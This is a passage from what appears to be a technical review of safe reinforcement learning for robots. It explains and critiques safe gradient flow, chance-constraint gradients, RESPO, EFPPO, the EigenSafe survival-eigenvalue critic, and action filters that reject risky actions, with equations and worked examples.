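A state-dependent multiplier doesn't by itself rule out the fast crossing. In the experiments, ALaM averages the predicted cost over five actions drawn from the policy in each state, so a policy that goes fast 29% of the time in one state can still meet that state's limit. Ruling out the fast action requires checking each action, as the mask in SQRL does.

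### Solving for the limit at each update

Instead of letting a multiplier drift towards the right value, a program can calculate the best step that respects the limit. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called safe gradient flow. They write the negative return as $V_0(\theta)$ and the expected cost minus its limit as $V_1(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights. The new weights $y$ solve a small convex problem:

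$$\min_y\; \nabla V_0^\top (y-\theta) + \frac{1}{2h}\lVert y-\theta\rVert^2$$
$$\text{subject to}\quad \alpha h V_1 + \nabla V_1^\top (y-\theta) + \frac{1}{2h}\lVert y-\theta\rVert^2 \le 0$$

The first line favours a higher return and a small step. The second lets the predicted cost use up only part of the remaining slack. Its squared term allows for errors in the linear prediction, which grow with step size. Conservative Safety Critics similarly limits each change of policy. The number $h$ sets the step size, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the policy may approach the limit.

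The problem has an exact formula for its solution, so the program doesn't need a numerical solver. When the limit restricts the step, the formula is

$$y = \theta - \frac{h}{1+u}\,\big(\nabla V_0 + u\,\nabla V_1\big)$$

where $u$ plays the part of the multiplier. The program computes it afresh from the current gradients and slack, so $u$ doesn't accumulate past violations.

In the room-crossing example, $\theta$ is the probability of going fast, $h = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$. The method starts from a fully careful policy. An unrestricted first step would raise $\theta$ to 0.15, but the constraint limits it to 0.07. The policy goes fast 24% of the time after five updates and 28% after ten. It approaches the 29% mixture without exceeding the limit, while $u$ rises from 0.75 towards 4.29.

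This calculation uses exact values, but a real program must estimate them from episodes. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the current policy is safe and the program runs enough episodes, the next policy is safe with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, for any chosen $\delta$. They tested the method on two simulated robots that steer around obstacles and compared it with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an earlier method that also solves for a step of limited size. Each table entry gives the final return and the share of policies during training that met the cost limit.

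| Method | Point robot | Wheeled robot |
|---|---|---|
| Learned multiplier, starting at 0 | −53.0 (26.7%) | −60.5 (2.2%) |
| Learned multiplier, starting at 4 | −55.5 (85.4%) | −60.7 (83.3%) |
| CPO | −41.3 (99.9%) | −61.5 (99.7%) |
| Safe gradient flow | −40.0 (99.96%) | −48.0 (99.8%) |

The difference from a learned multiplier is very large, but meeting the cost limit doesn't ensure that collisions are rare. Mestres and colleagues chose the cost so that, without discounting, a policy within the limit avoids collisions for a whole run with probability above $1 - \beta T$. For the point robot, with $\beta = 0.01$ and $T = 50$, this guarantees a probability of only 50%. For the wheeled robot, $\beta$ is 0.05, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

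The method also needs a lot of data. The point robot ran 100 episodes for each of 1,500 updates, or 150,000 in total, and the wheeled robot ran 800,000. The proof can require far more, depending on a margin that combines the policy's slack with the size of its next step. For a margin of 0.1 and $\delta = 0.05$, it requires about 600,000 episodes per update just to estimate the cost. Estimating the gradient of the cost takes far more, because that number also grows with the number of policy weights, which is 800 for the point robot. Mestres and colleagues suggest that their bounds are conservative for this task, since even 10 episodes per update left fewer than 0.4% of policies over the limit. Every episode must come from the current policy, so the program can't reuse earlier episodes from a replay buffer, a restriction they plan to remove.

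### Training on the probability itself

Instead of limiting an expected cost, a program can train on the chance constraint itself. The gradient that Chen and colleagues derived for the survival probability is

$$\nabla_\theta \Pr(\text{safe}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,G \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $G$ is 1 if the whole run was safe and 0 otherwise. After a safe run, the update makes every action in that run more likely. If the run had a failure, even at the last step, this part of the update is zero. A policy that fails in 99 runs out of 100 therefore learns about safety only from the one safe run.

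Their improved version replaces $G$ at step $t$ with a product of two factors. The first is 1 if the robot has been safe up to that step and 0 otherwise. The second is the probability of staying safe for the rest of the run after taking the action $a_t$, which a safety critic with a fixed horizon estimates. The policy can now learn something about the first 79 actions of a run that fails at step 80. Chen and colleagues prove that the factor multiplying the gradients varies less from run to run in this version, but their proof doesn't cover the gradients themselves.

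Their training algorithm runs one episode, updates the policy once with both gradients, and then updates the multiplier according to whether the episode was safe. With a 5% limit on failure and the learning rate of 0.002 they used in a navigation task, each failed episode raises $\lambda$ by 0.0019 and each safe episode lowers it by 0.0001. These changes cancel out when one episode in twenty fails.

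In that task, $\lambda$ started at 0 and settled at an average of about 10 with the improved gradient, so training must have included more than 5,000 failed runs. That many failures are harmless for a simulated point but would be unacceptable for a walking robot. A larger learning rate would reduce the number of failures but make the multiplier less steady.

The guarantee is that, in the long run, the average survival probability of all the policies produced during training is at least $1 - \delta$. A method that alternated between policies with 100% and 90% survival would therefore satisfy a 95% requirement. The proof also assumes that the program finds a nearly optimal policy for each value of the multiplier, whereas the experiments make a single update per value.

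Chen and colleagues compared their method with an unconstrained policy and with one constrained by a limit on cumulative cost. In the lunar lander task, a run is safe if the simulated spacecraft stays below a speed limit throughout, and the required probability of safety is 95%. The other tasks come from Safety Gym. The table gives the return in brackets.

| Task | No constraint | Cumulative cost | Chance constraint |
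|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 84.3% safe | 89.0% safe | 95.3% safe |
| Point robot | 80.6% safe (14.8) | 89.4% safe (5.6) | 94.3% safe (6.8) |
| Car robot | 79.9% safe (17.7) | 89.4% safe (7.9) | 99.1% safe (14.6) |

In Safety Gym, policies trained with the chance constraint were safer and earned more return than those trained with the cumulative constraint, but these figures come from only ten policies with five test episodes each. The lunar lander result comes from 200 episodes for each of ten training runs. With the first version of the gradient, the lander was safe in 93.3% of episodes, so part of the gain came from the better estimate.

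It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from the constraint itself. In theory, a cumulative limit strict enough to guarantee 95% safety is the more cautious of the two. The 89% result means training either failed to meet that limit or used a looser one.

In the navigation task, the survival estimate was a simple function of the distance to the nearest obstacle, with two learned parameters. The location of danger was therefore built into the function, whereas a critic for a walking robot would have to learn from falls which situations are dangerous.

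### When no action is safe

A robot that has tipped too far may have no action that meets the risk limit. If the limit is 0.03 and the best action still has a 0.6 risk of a fall, a separate multiplier for that state rises by at least 0.57 times the learning rate at every update, without end. A single multiplier for all states is updated using the average violation, so the robot may become more cautious in places where it was already safe.

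RESPO, which Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed for random environments, treats such states differently. It trains a network $p(s)$ to estimate the likelihood of a future violation, and minimises

$$(1-p(s))\,\big[-V(s) + \lambda V_c(s)\big] + p(s)\,V_c(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the expected return and $V_c(s)$ the expected discounted cost. Where $p(s)$ is 0, this is the usual objective with a multiplier. Where it is 1, the reward drops out and the policy only reduces the cost. In between, the balance shifts gradually. With $\lambda = 4.3$, cost has 4.3 times the weight of reward in a state with $p = 0$, and about 13 times in a state with $p = 0.9$.

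The failure likelihood $p$ should describe the safest possible policy, because a state where the current policy fails may still be safe under another one. Ganai and colleagues try to ensure this by making the two critics learn fastest, followed by the policy, then $p$, and finally the multiplier. When $p$ learned too fast, it described the current policy's failures instead. When it learned too slowly, the multiplier became very large before $p$ could catch up. In both cases the robot became too cautious and earned little reward.

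If motion is deterministic and the discount factor is close enough to 1, the best policy under this objective returns to safety whenever possible, at the lowest discounted cost. If motion is noisy, training provably converges to a locally optimal policy, assuming a finite number of states and actions, but this result doesn't bound the failure probability.

Noise also makes the meaning of $p$ depend on the discount factor. The network learns from the rule $p(s) = \gamma\,p(s')$ in safe states and $p(s) = 1$ in unsafe ones, so it estimates the discounted failure probability. On the earlier ledge, $p$ at the centre is 0.10 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.58 with $\gamma = 0.99$. If no policy could lower these values, the weight on reward there would be 0.90 or 0.42, depending only on $\gamma$. Without discounting, $p$ would be 1 everywhere and the robot would ignore its task.

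Ganai and colleagues compared RESPO with seven other constrained methods on simulated robots in three benchmark suites. RESPO usually earned the highest reward of the constrained methods with few violations, and it had no violations on HalfCheetah, a running robot. In a task with buttons and moving obstacles, a method designed for deterministic motion earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations. PPO with an ordinary multiplier and a cost limit of 0 had few violations, but its reward was close to zero.

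RESPO also kept two simulated drones away from the walls as they flew through a narrow tunnel, while drones controlled by the other methods shown hit the walls. The paper leaves limiting violations during training to future work, so these results are more about the trained policy than about failures during training.

### A cost budget instead of a multiplier

If a constraint allows no violation, there is never any slack, so its multiplier $\lambda$ can only rise. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) argues that large multipliers make the policy's gradients too large. Dividing the gradient by $1 + \lambda$, as Stooke and colleagues do, prevents this but makes the task's part of the gradient vanish.

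Their method, EFPPO, uses a budget $z$ for the cost of the task, such as the time the robot spends away from its goal. For a given budget, it looks for the policy that minimises

$$\max\Big\{\max_{k} h(x_k),\;\; \sum_k l(x_k) - z\Big\}$$

Here $h(x_k)$ is positive if the robot is in an unsafe state at step $k$, and $l(x_k)$ is the task cost of that step. The method then searches for the smallest budget at which this value is zero or less, which means the robot stays safe and within budget.

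Suppose a short route has a cost of 5 but cuts 0.2 m into an obstacle, while a long route has a cost of 8 and clears it by 0.1 m. With a budget of 6, the short route scores 0.2 and the long one scores 2. The policy takes the short route because its score is lower, but a positive score means the budget is too small. With a budget of 8, the long route scores 0 and the short one still scores 0.2, so the policy takes the long route. The search ends at 8 because no smaller budget brings either score down to 0.

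During a run, the program subtracts each step's cost from the budget and gives the remainder to the policy as an extra input, so one network can learn the best behaviour for many budgets. The budget only shifts one of the two quantities being compared, so it never inflates the gradients. It also has the same units as the task cost, which makes its likely range easier to guess than a multiplier's.

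So and Fan train the policy with EFPPO, a modified version of PPO. In their hardest task, a simulated F-16 fighter jet with 17 state variables had to settle at a low altitude without hitting the ground or leaving a flight corridor. Across their tasks, EFPPO was at least as safe as existing methods, and it improved stability tenfold because the systems could settle from a wider range of starting states.

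The method assumes deterministic motion, and randomness makes its safety test unreliable. So and Fan let the policy choose actions at random during training and average over those choices one step at a time. If a random choice leads 0.2 m into an obstacle one time in ten and otherwise clears it by 0.1 m, the average is −0.07 m, where a negative value means clearance. With a large enough budget, the method counts this as safe despite the 10% chance of a collision. Jang and colleagues later compared EigenSafe with EFPPO and RESPO by survival probability.

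## Constraining the long-run survival rate

RESPO and EFPPO both have difficulty when noise makes an eventual failure certain. EigenSafe assumes that the robot will eventually fail and limits how quickly its chance of survival shrinks. Jang and colleagues presented the full method, including its use in reinforcement learning, at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026. EigenSafe's critic learns the factor by which survival probability shrinks per step in the long run under the current policy, and a score that ranks states and actions by their relative chance of survival under that policy.

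### Carrying survival forward one step

Let $S_t(s)$ be the probability that a robot starting in state $s$ under a fixed policy is still safe after $t$ steps. $S_0$ is 1 in every safe state. To survive $t+1$ steps, the robot has to survive one step and then $t$ more from wherever it lands:

$$S_{t+1}(s) = \sum_{s' \text{ safe}} p(s' \mid s)\, S_t(s')$$

The right-hand side applies an *operator*, a rule that turns one function of the state into another. This operator replaces the value at each state with the average value one step later, counting failure as zero. If we write $\mathcal{T}$ for the operator, then applying it $t$ times to the constant function 1 gives $S_t$.

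On the ledge from the earlier sections, $\mathcal{T}$ is a table of four numbers:

$$\mathcal{T} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.5 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row holds the probabilities of moving from the centre to the centre and to the edge, and the bottom row holds the probabilities of moving from the edge to the same two places. The bottom row adds up to 0.9 because the robot falls from the edge with probability 0.1. Multiplying the table by the values (1, 1) gives one-step survival probabilities of 1 from the centre and 0.9 from the edge. Multiplying the table by these results gives two-step survival probabilities of 0.99 and 0.86.

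An *eigenfunction* is a function that the operator only rescales, and the *eigenvalue* is the scaling factor. The ledge has two such pairs:

- The eigenvalue 0.9854 belongs to a score of 1 at the centre and 0.854 at the edge.
- The eigenvalue 0.3146 belongs to a score of 1 at the centre and −5.854 at the edge.

The starting values (1, 1) are a mixture of these two functions, with weights of 1.022 and −0.022. Each further step multiplies each part by its own eigenvalue, so

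$$S_t(C) = 1.022 \times 0.9854^t - 0.022 \times 0.3146^t$$
$$S_t(E) = 1.022 \times 0.854 \times 0.9854^t + 0.127 \times 0.3146^t$$

After five steps, the terms with 0.3146 contribute less than 0.0004, so the survival probability is approximately a constant times a score for the starting state times $0.9854^t$. Over 100 steps, this gives 0.235 from the centre and 0.201 from the edge, matching the step-by-step calculation.

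Jang and colleagues show that a robot with continuous joint angles behaves in the same way, under assumptions about its noise:

$$S_t(s) \approx c\,\phi(s)\,\kappa^t$$

Here $\kappa$ is the *dominant eigenvalue*, the largest in absolute value, and $\phi$ is the *dominant eigenfunction*. Because $\mathcal{T}$ keeps non-negative functions non-negative, $\kappa$ and $\phi$ can't be negative. Because it never raises a function's largest value, $\kappa$ can't exceed 1. The approximation error shrinks faster than $\kappa^t$.

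$\kappa$ is the same wherever the robot starts, so it measures the policy as a whole, while $\phi$ compares starting states. In Jang and colleagues' small grid world example, the robot moves in its intended direction with probability 0.6, and $\phi$ ranges from 0.286 to 1 across the cells. In the long run, a robot that starts in the worst cell is therefore 29% as likely to survive as one that starts in the best.

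To guide a policy, the critic also has to compare actions. The score $\psi(s,a)$, which has the same dominant eigenvalue, ranks state-action pairs by the chance of survival if the robot takes action $a$ and then follows its policy. Suppose the robot at the edge can also take a careful step, which returns it to the centre with probability 0.7, leaves it at the edge with probability 0.28 and makes it fall with probability 0.02. This step scores 12% higher than the usual behaviour. For a robot starting at the edge, taking the step once raises the probability of surviving 100 steps from 0.201 to 0.224. If the robot takes it on every visit to the edge, the eigenvalue rises from 0.9854 to 0.9976 and the survival probability rises to 0.766.

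### Where the surviving robots are

Mathematicians studied long-run survival well before safety critics existed, mostly in populations that must eventually die out. *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes* (Méléard and Villemonais, 2011) surveys this work, which centres on the *quasi-stationary distribution*, a distribution over states that stays the same from step to step among surviving members.

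If many robots walk the ledge independently, in the long run 85.4% of the survivors are at the centre and 14.6% are at the edge. One in ten of those at the edge falls at the next step, so 1.46% of the survivors fall per step, and this fraction is $1 - \kappa$. For a process with finitely many states, *Entropy of absorbed Markov chains* (2019) shows that the probability of surviving $k$ steps is exactly $\kappa^k$ if the process starts in its long-run distribution among survivors. The state from which it fails is then independent of when it fails.

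The constant $c$ also comes from the quasi-stationary distribution. It is 1 divided by the survivors' average score, which is 0.979 on the ledge, so $c$ is 1.022 there. EigenSafe doesn't learn $c$, so its score ranks states but isn't a probability. To get a survival probability, a designer would have to estimate $c$ separately, for instance from the scores along runs that lasted a long time.

*Metastable Walking Machines* (Byl and Tedrake, 2009) applied the same mathematics to walking. Its simplest model is a rimless wheel with eight spokes that rolls downhill, landing on one spoke after another. The slope varies randomly from one impact to the next, with a mean of 8 degrees and a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. The eigenvalue that governs survival was 0.999998446, which corresponds to an average of about 643,600 steps before the wheel stops. The next eigenvalue was about 0.5, so the influence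 of the starting speed roughly halved with each step.

Byl and Tedrake needed a model of the wheel and a grid of 250 speeds to build the table of transition probabilities. A legged robot with dozens of state variables has far too many states for such a table. EigenSafe instead uses neural networks to estimate the dominant eigenvalue and its scores from recorded transitions, without a model of the robot's dynamics.

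### How close to 1 the eigenvalue must be

Small differences in $\kappa$ matter because they compound at every step. The table leaves aside the state factor $c\,\phi(s)$.

| Dominant eigenvalue | Survival over 400 steps | Average steps before failure | Average time at 50 steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.8% | 100 | 2 seconds |
| 0.999 | 67% | 1,000 | 20 seconds |
| 0.9999 | 96% | 10,000 | 3 minutes |
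| 0.99999 | 99.6% | 100,000 | 33 minutes |

A robot that survives 99.9% of its steps in the long run fails in a third of its 400-step episodes. To limit failures to 1% of episodes, $\kappa$ has to be about 0.999975. An error of 0.001 in the estimate would hide the difference between a good policy and a useless one, so the critic has to be far more precise than a typical return critic.

### Learning the eigenvalue and the scores together

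For each stored transition, the program draws the next action $a'$ from the current policy and compares the score after the step with the score before it. Apart from the weights on its two parts, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\psi(s',a') - \kappa\,\psi(s,a)\big)^2\Big] + \Big(\max_{(s,a)} \psi(s,a) - 1\Big)^2$$

where $\psi(s',a')$ is 0 if $s'$ is a failure. The first part trains both the network $\psi$ and the single number $\kappa$. As with other critics, the program treats the score of the next state as a fixed target during each update.

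The second part keeps the highest score in the data near 1. Without it, training could set every score to zero, which satisfies the first part perfectly. On a noisy robot, this would leave less error than the correct scores do, because the next score varies. From the edge of the ledge, it is sometimes 1, sometimes 0.854 and sometimes 0, and no single prediction matches all three.

The loss alone doesn't single out the dominant pair, since every eigenvalue and its eigenfunction satisfy the same equation. Jang and colleagues rely instead on a resemblance to *power iteration*, a classical method for finding the dominant pair. It applies the operator, records the largest resulting value as the new estimate of the eigenvalue, divides everything by that value and repeats. On the ledge, starting from scores of 1 for both positions, it gives:

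| Round | Eigenvalue estimate | Score at the centre | Score at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0000 | 1 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.9900 | 1 | 0.869 |
| 3 | 0.9869 | 1 | 0.859 |
| 4 | 0.9859 | 1 | 0.856 |
| Final value | 0.9854 | 1 | 0.854 |

The error falls to about a third in each round. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted critic on the same ledge needed 28 rounds to halve its error. Power iteration is faster because its speed depends on the ratio between the two eigenvalues, 0.3146 and 0.9854, rather than on how far ahead the failures lie. However, all the estimates in the table are too optimistic until they converge.

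Jang and colleagues also offer an optional penalty on negative scores. They prove that every real eigenfunction other than the dominant one takes both positive and negative values, such as the −5.854 on the ledge, so the penalty steers training away from the wrong solutions. They found that the main loss usually converges without it. They have not proved that a neural network trained this way reaches the dominant pair.

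The method needs no discount factor, because the program learns the shrinking factor from the data and the normalisation fixes the scale of the scores.

### From one limit to a condition on every step

The safety requirement is a lower limit on the eigenvalue, $\kappa \ge \kappa_0$. This describes the whole policy, and a program that works through a batch of stored transitions can't read off how changing one action would affect it. Jang and colleagues therefore replace it with a condition on single transitions:

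$$\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(s',a') \mid s,a\big] \ge \kappa_0\,\psi(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

The condition requires the expected score after one step to be at least $\kappa_0$ times the current score. If this holds everywhere, applying it $n$ times shows that the expected score after $n$ steps is at least $\kappa_0^n$ times the original. No score can shrink more slowly than $\kappa^n$ in the long run, so $\kappa$ must be at least $\kappa_0$. Conversely, if $\kappa \ge \kappa_0$, the dominant eigenfunction meets the condition.

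The argument works for any non-negative score that isn't zero everywhere, so the program can test a changed policy using the old policy's scores. But the bound is only useful if the scores are accurate. With scores of 1 and 0.85 on the ledge, the expected score shrinks by a factor of 0.985 from the centre and 0.988 from the edge, which proves that $\kappa$ is at least 0.985. With scores of 1 and 0.90, the factors are 0.990 and 0.956, and the proven bound falls to 0.956. An error of 0.05 in one score therefore reduces the guaranteed average run from about 67 steps to 22.

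To enforce the condition, the program adds a term to soft actor-critic's objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda(s,a)\,\min\big\{\epsilon,\; \psi(s',a') - \kappa_0\,\psi(s,a)\big\}\Big]$$

The policy maximises this and the multiplier $\lambda$ minimises it. Where a step loses too much score, $\lambda$ rises, and the policy shifts towards next actions $a'$ with better scores. The small positive number $\epsilon$, 0.001 in the experiments, caps the credit for a step that meets the condition, so $\lambda$ can fall again slowly when there is slack.

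In theory, $\lambda$ depends on the state and action, because each pair has its own constraint. In the reinforcement learning experiments, Jang and colleagues used a single value for all pairs. They found that a more flexible multiplier wasn't critical and that the single one grew large enough to enforce the constraint. However, using a single multiplier removes the guarantee for individual steps, because gains in some states can offset losses in others up to the cap.

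### What the theory assumes about the robot

The approximation $c\,\phi(s)\,\kappa^t$ rests on three assumptions, which Jang and colleagues consider mild for real robots:

- The safe set is *compact*, meaning bounded and including its own boundary. Joint limits and a finite workspace usually ensure this.
- The probability density of the next state varies continuously with the current state. Impacts with the ground are abrupt, but random noise blurs them.
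- The motion *mixes*: within some fixed number of steps, the robot has a chance of getting from any safe state to any region of the safe set without failing.

The density assumption is stricter than it looks. In a test from the 2025 version of their work, a point moves along a line, and its state is its position and speed. A single random number per step disturbs both, so the possible next states lie on a line in the position-speed plane and have no density there. After two steps, the possible states spread over the plane, so the conclusion probably still holds. A robot with dozens of state variables and noise in only a few motors would need more steps for its possible states to spread out this way.

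Mixing is the more serious problem. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that it may take very many steps when noise is low, but argue that the guarantees only require that number to exist. This is true of the limit as $t$ grows, but a robot that runs for 400 steps may never get near that limit. Méléard and Villemonais raise the same issue for populations, where survivors may settle into the quasi-stationary distribution long before the typical extinction time or only long after it.

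Suppose a robot works in an office, where its risk of failure is 1 in 10,000 per step, or in a workshop, where it is 1 in 1,000. It switches between them with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per step. The dominant eigenvalue, 0.99989, gives an estimate of 96% survival over 400 steps when used alone, but a robot that starts in the workshop has a 67% chance of surviving. The full formula is even less accurate, giving about 1%, because the workshop's score is only 0.011. Its estimate comes within 10% of the true survival probability after about 7,500 steps, when a robot that started in the workshop has a 99.5% chance of having failed.

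The eigenvalue here mostly reflects the survival rate in the office, so a policy can meet a limit on $\kappa$ because it has one very safe region, even if the robot starts outside it. The condition on single transitions doesn't prevent this, since a score that is already near zero can hardly fall further. A designer would also have to require a minimum score in the states where the robot starts.

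Champagnat and Villemonais (2014), in *Exponential convergence to quasi-stationary distribution and Q-process*, give a condition that shows how fast the survivors forget where they started. It uses two numbers. $c_1$ measures how much the survivors' distributions after $t_0$ steps overlap for all possible starting states. $c_2$ compares survival from that shared region with survival from the safest state. The distance from the quasi-stationary distribution is then at most

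$$2\,(1 - c_1 c_2)^{\lfloor t/t_0 \rfloor}$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. On the ledge, with $t_0 = 1$, $c_1$ is 0.66 and $c_2$ is 0.98, so the bound shrinks by a factor of 0.36 per step, close to the true factor of 0.32. For the office and the workshop, the overlap after one step is about 0.00002. Jang and colleagues don't estimate either number for their robots.

A walking gait raises another difficulty because it repeats. Jang and colleagues give the example of a process that alternates between two states and fails half the time. Its eigenvalues, 0.5 and −0.5, are equal in magnitude, so neither dominates. A robot that alternates between its left and right legs with little noise comes close to this pattern. Byl and Tedrake avoid the problem by recording the state once per step, at the same point in the gait, whereas a critic trained on every motor command is trained on states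 from the whole cycle.

### A target that a noisy robot can't reach

Jang and colleagues recommend a target eigenvalue of 1 or very close to it, and used exactly 1 in all their reinforcement learning experiments. Mestres and colleagues' argument about finite failure times implies that every policy has an eigenvalue below 1 when the noise is unbounded, so no policy can satisfy the constraint with a target of 1. If the scores are exact, every state-action pair then falls short of the condition by $(1-\kappa)\,\psi(s,a)$ on average, and nothing stops the multiplier from rising.

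The cap on credit adds to the shortfall. On the ledge, a move from the centre to the edge counts as −0.146, but the move back counts as only +0.001. With the cap, the average loss per step for robots in the quasi-stationary distribution is 0.025 instead of the true 0.014.

In practice, training ends before the multiplier grows without limit, and the resulting policy may be a good compromise. But the designer hasn't chosen a level of risk. The balance between reward and safety depends on the multiplier's learning rate and the length of training, much as it would with a hand-tuned penalty. A target such as 0.9999 would specify the acceptable risk, but it would be meaningful only if the critic could distinguish 0.9999 from 0.999.

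The stored data make that hard. The replay buffer in the experiments holds 50,000 transitions, or 125 episodes of 400 steps. A policy that survives 95% of such episodes would leave about six failures in the buffer, and only about one in fifteen training batches of 512 transitions would contain a failure.

The program also checks the condition only on transitions in the buffer, although the proof requires it everywhere. Suppose the buffer for the ledge contains no steps that start from the edge, and the critic gives both positions a score of 1. From the centre, the expected score after one step is 1, so the policy appears to meet a target of exactly 1. Only data from the edge would show that one step in ten ends in a fall.

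Jang and colleagues acknowledge that when the policy and the critic learn at the same time, EigenSafe may overestimate the safety of some areas until the policy has settled. In the 2025 version, they reported that the learned eigenvalue often exceeded 1, which a true eigenvalue cannot do. For the point on a line without noise, it was 1.0042 instead of 1. Over 400 steps, that error would multiply the estimated survival probability by more than 5.

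They plan to counter the bias with double Q-learning, which trains two critics, and conservative Q-learning, which Conservative Safety Critics adapted. For now, the estimates are least reliable early in training, when a robot falls most often.

### Four simulated tasks

In the 2025 version, Jang and colleagues tested whether the scores remain useful when permanent safety is impossible. They used the point on a line, which has to keep its position and speed within limits, to compare EigenSafe with a critic based on *reachability analysis*, which looks for states from which a controller can stay safe forever. Both found roughly the same safe region without noise. When noise was added, the reachability critic found no safe states, but EigenSafe still ranked the states sensibly. It learned an eigenvalue of 0.9652, which means an average of about 29 steps before failure.

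The 2026 version trains policies on four modified benchmark tasks:

| Task | Reward | Safety requirement | Longest episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheetahLow, a two-legged runner | Forward speed | Keep the torso below a set height | 200 steps |
| HopperHigh, a one-legged hopper | Forward speed | Keep the torso above a set height | 400 steps |
| LunarLanderHard, a spacecraft | Progress towards the pad and a successful landing | Stay within limits on speed, tilt and horizontal position | 400 steps |
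| AntBall, a four-legged robot | Forward speed | Keep a loose ball on a plate on its back | 400 steps |

Jang and colleagues compared EigenSafe with plain soft actor-critic; RESPO, which weighs reward against a predicted likelihood of violation; and EFPPO, which searches over a cost budget. They trained each method with four random seeds and ran five test episodes per seed at each of the last three evaluations, for a total of 60 episodes per method and task. They plotted total reward against the number of steps before the first failure, and EigenSafe had the best balance of the two in all four tasks.

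Jang and colleagues describe the size of EigenSafe's advantage in different ways. They call the results comparable to those of modern baselines in the paper's introduction, but report a better balance in the results section. On their project page, they say that EigenSafe consistently earned more reward with better constraint satisfaction. The plots show averages with the lowest and highest values, and the paper gives no failure rates. The number of steps before the first failure also distinguishes poorly between good policies, because it can't exceed the length of the episode.

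Jang and colleagues attribute the advantage to a more accurate assessment of safety. This is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate that effect. EigenSafe differs from the other methods in more than its critic, and EFPPO needed a rescaled reward to fit the tasks. The other methods also all used the same settings, which may suit some better than others. A fairer test of the critic would replace it with a discounted one and leave the rest of EigenSafe unchanged. Jang and colleagues also call their critic calibrated, but they don't compare its predictions with observed survival frequencies.

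The tasks are also less noisy than one would expect from the theory. In the 2025 version, Jang and colleagues describe the cheetah's simulator as deterministic, with frequent contacts that make its motion look random. The four task descriptions mention no added motor or sensor noise, so much of the randomness comes from the starting positions and the policy's own exploration. The learning curves show the reward and the time to first failure improving during training, but not how many failures the robots had along the way.

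### A robot arm with a bowl of almonds

In the only physical test, Jang and colleagues used the scores to choose between actions, without updating the policy. They had a UR3 robot arm lift a bowl of almonds and empty it into a pan on a toy stove. A run failed if the arm hit something or if almonds landed outside the pan. A ready-made image network reduced the images from two cameras to 768 numbers, and the program added eight more for the position of the arm and gripper.

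People controlled the arm remotely to record 150 successful demonstrations and 203 failed ones. Jang and colleagues collected at least 50 failures of each of four types: hitting the ground, spilling almonds while lifting the bowl, dropping them on the way to the pan and pouring them outside it. The imitation policy and the critic both learned from these recordings, and the critic's loss used the recorded next actions. The critic's scores therefore reflect how the demonstrators behaved, including their failures, rather than how the arm behaves once the scores influence its choices.

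At each step, the imitation policy proposed 50 actions, the critic ranked them, and the arm took the one at a chosen rank. Jang and colleagues ran 20 trials for each of five ranks:

- The tenth-ranked action gave the best results, both for safety and for completing the task.
- Results got worse as the arm took lower-ranked actions, down to the fiftieth.
- The top-ranked action broke the pattern and did worse than the tenth.

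They attribute the exception to the critic's errors on unfamiliar actions. Of 50 scored actions, the one with the highest score is the most likely to be unlike any in the demonstrations, where the critic has no data to correct it. The same selection effect leads a policy to actions whose risk its critic underestimates. Choosing the action with the tenth-highest score avoids the worst of these errors, but finding the right rank requires trials on the robot.

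The arm was also safer with the tenth-ranked action than under a policy trained only on the successful demonstrations. Using the failed runs to train a critic was therefore more useful than discarding them. In one run of the unfiltered policy, the score dropped sharply when the gripper gripped the bowl badly, some time before the almonds spilled.

With 20 trials per rank, modest differences between neighbouring ranks could be due to chance. The result supports using the scores as a ranking, which doesn't require an accurate eigenvalue. The demonstrators' failure rate of 57% reflects how the researchers collected the data, so an eigenvalue learned from those data is a poor guide to how often the arm would fail in use. Jang and colleagues haven't yet trained a physical robot under the eigenvalue constraint.

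## Blocking or replacing risky actions during training

A constrained update changes the robot's average behaviour gradually, so the robot can still sample a single action that makes it fall. Suppose a robot draws each stride length from a normal distribution and falls whenever a stride exceeds a fixed limit, initially two standard deviations above the average. It falls on 2.3% of strides. If an update shortens the average stride by 0.14 standard deviations, about the most that Conservative Safety Critics allow, the rate drops to 1.6%, and the chance of a fall within 50 strides drops only from 68% to 56%. An action filter can reject the long strides before the robot takes them.

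### What to do with a rejected action

Some filters keep sampling actions from the policy until one has a predicted risk below the threshold. This works if the policy often proposes acceptable actions. If only 5% of its samples would pass, there is a 60% chance that ten samples all fail, and a 0.6% chance that 100 do. When no sample passes, SQRL and Conservative Safety Critics take the least risky one. A robot that has started to tip may have no good action to choose from, because all the samples come from the policy that made it tip.

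Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw replacements at random from the whole range of actions, so they can find actions that the policy would never output. If none passes the filter after a set number of draws, the robot takes a neutral action, such as a zero command. As a backup, the program checks at every time step that the robot could still stop without hitting anything. If the check fails, a failsafe controller carries out the last stopping manoeuvre that passed. This suits arms and wheeled robots, which are safe when they stand still, but a running quadruped can't stop safely in mid-stride. The check requires a model of the robot and known bounds on disturbances.

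Another option is to search for the action closest to the proposed one that a learned safety critic rates as safe. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the program takes a fixed number of small steps away from the proposed action, guided by the critic's gradient. If it finds no action that the critic rates as safe, a fallback policy takes over. Recovery RL skips the search and switches directly to a second policy.

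| Response to a rejected action | If no candidate passes |
|---|---|
| Draw again from the policy | Take the least risky candidate |
| Draw from the whole range of actions | Take a neutral action, with a failsafe stop behind it |
| Search for the nearest approved action | Hand over to a fallback policy |
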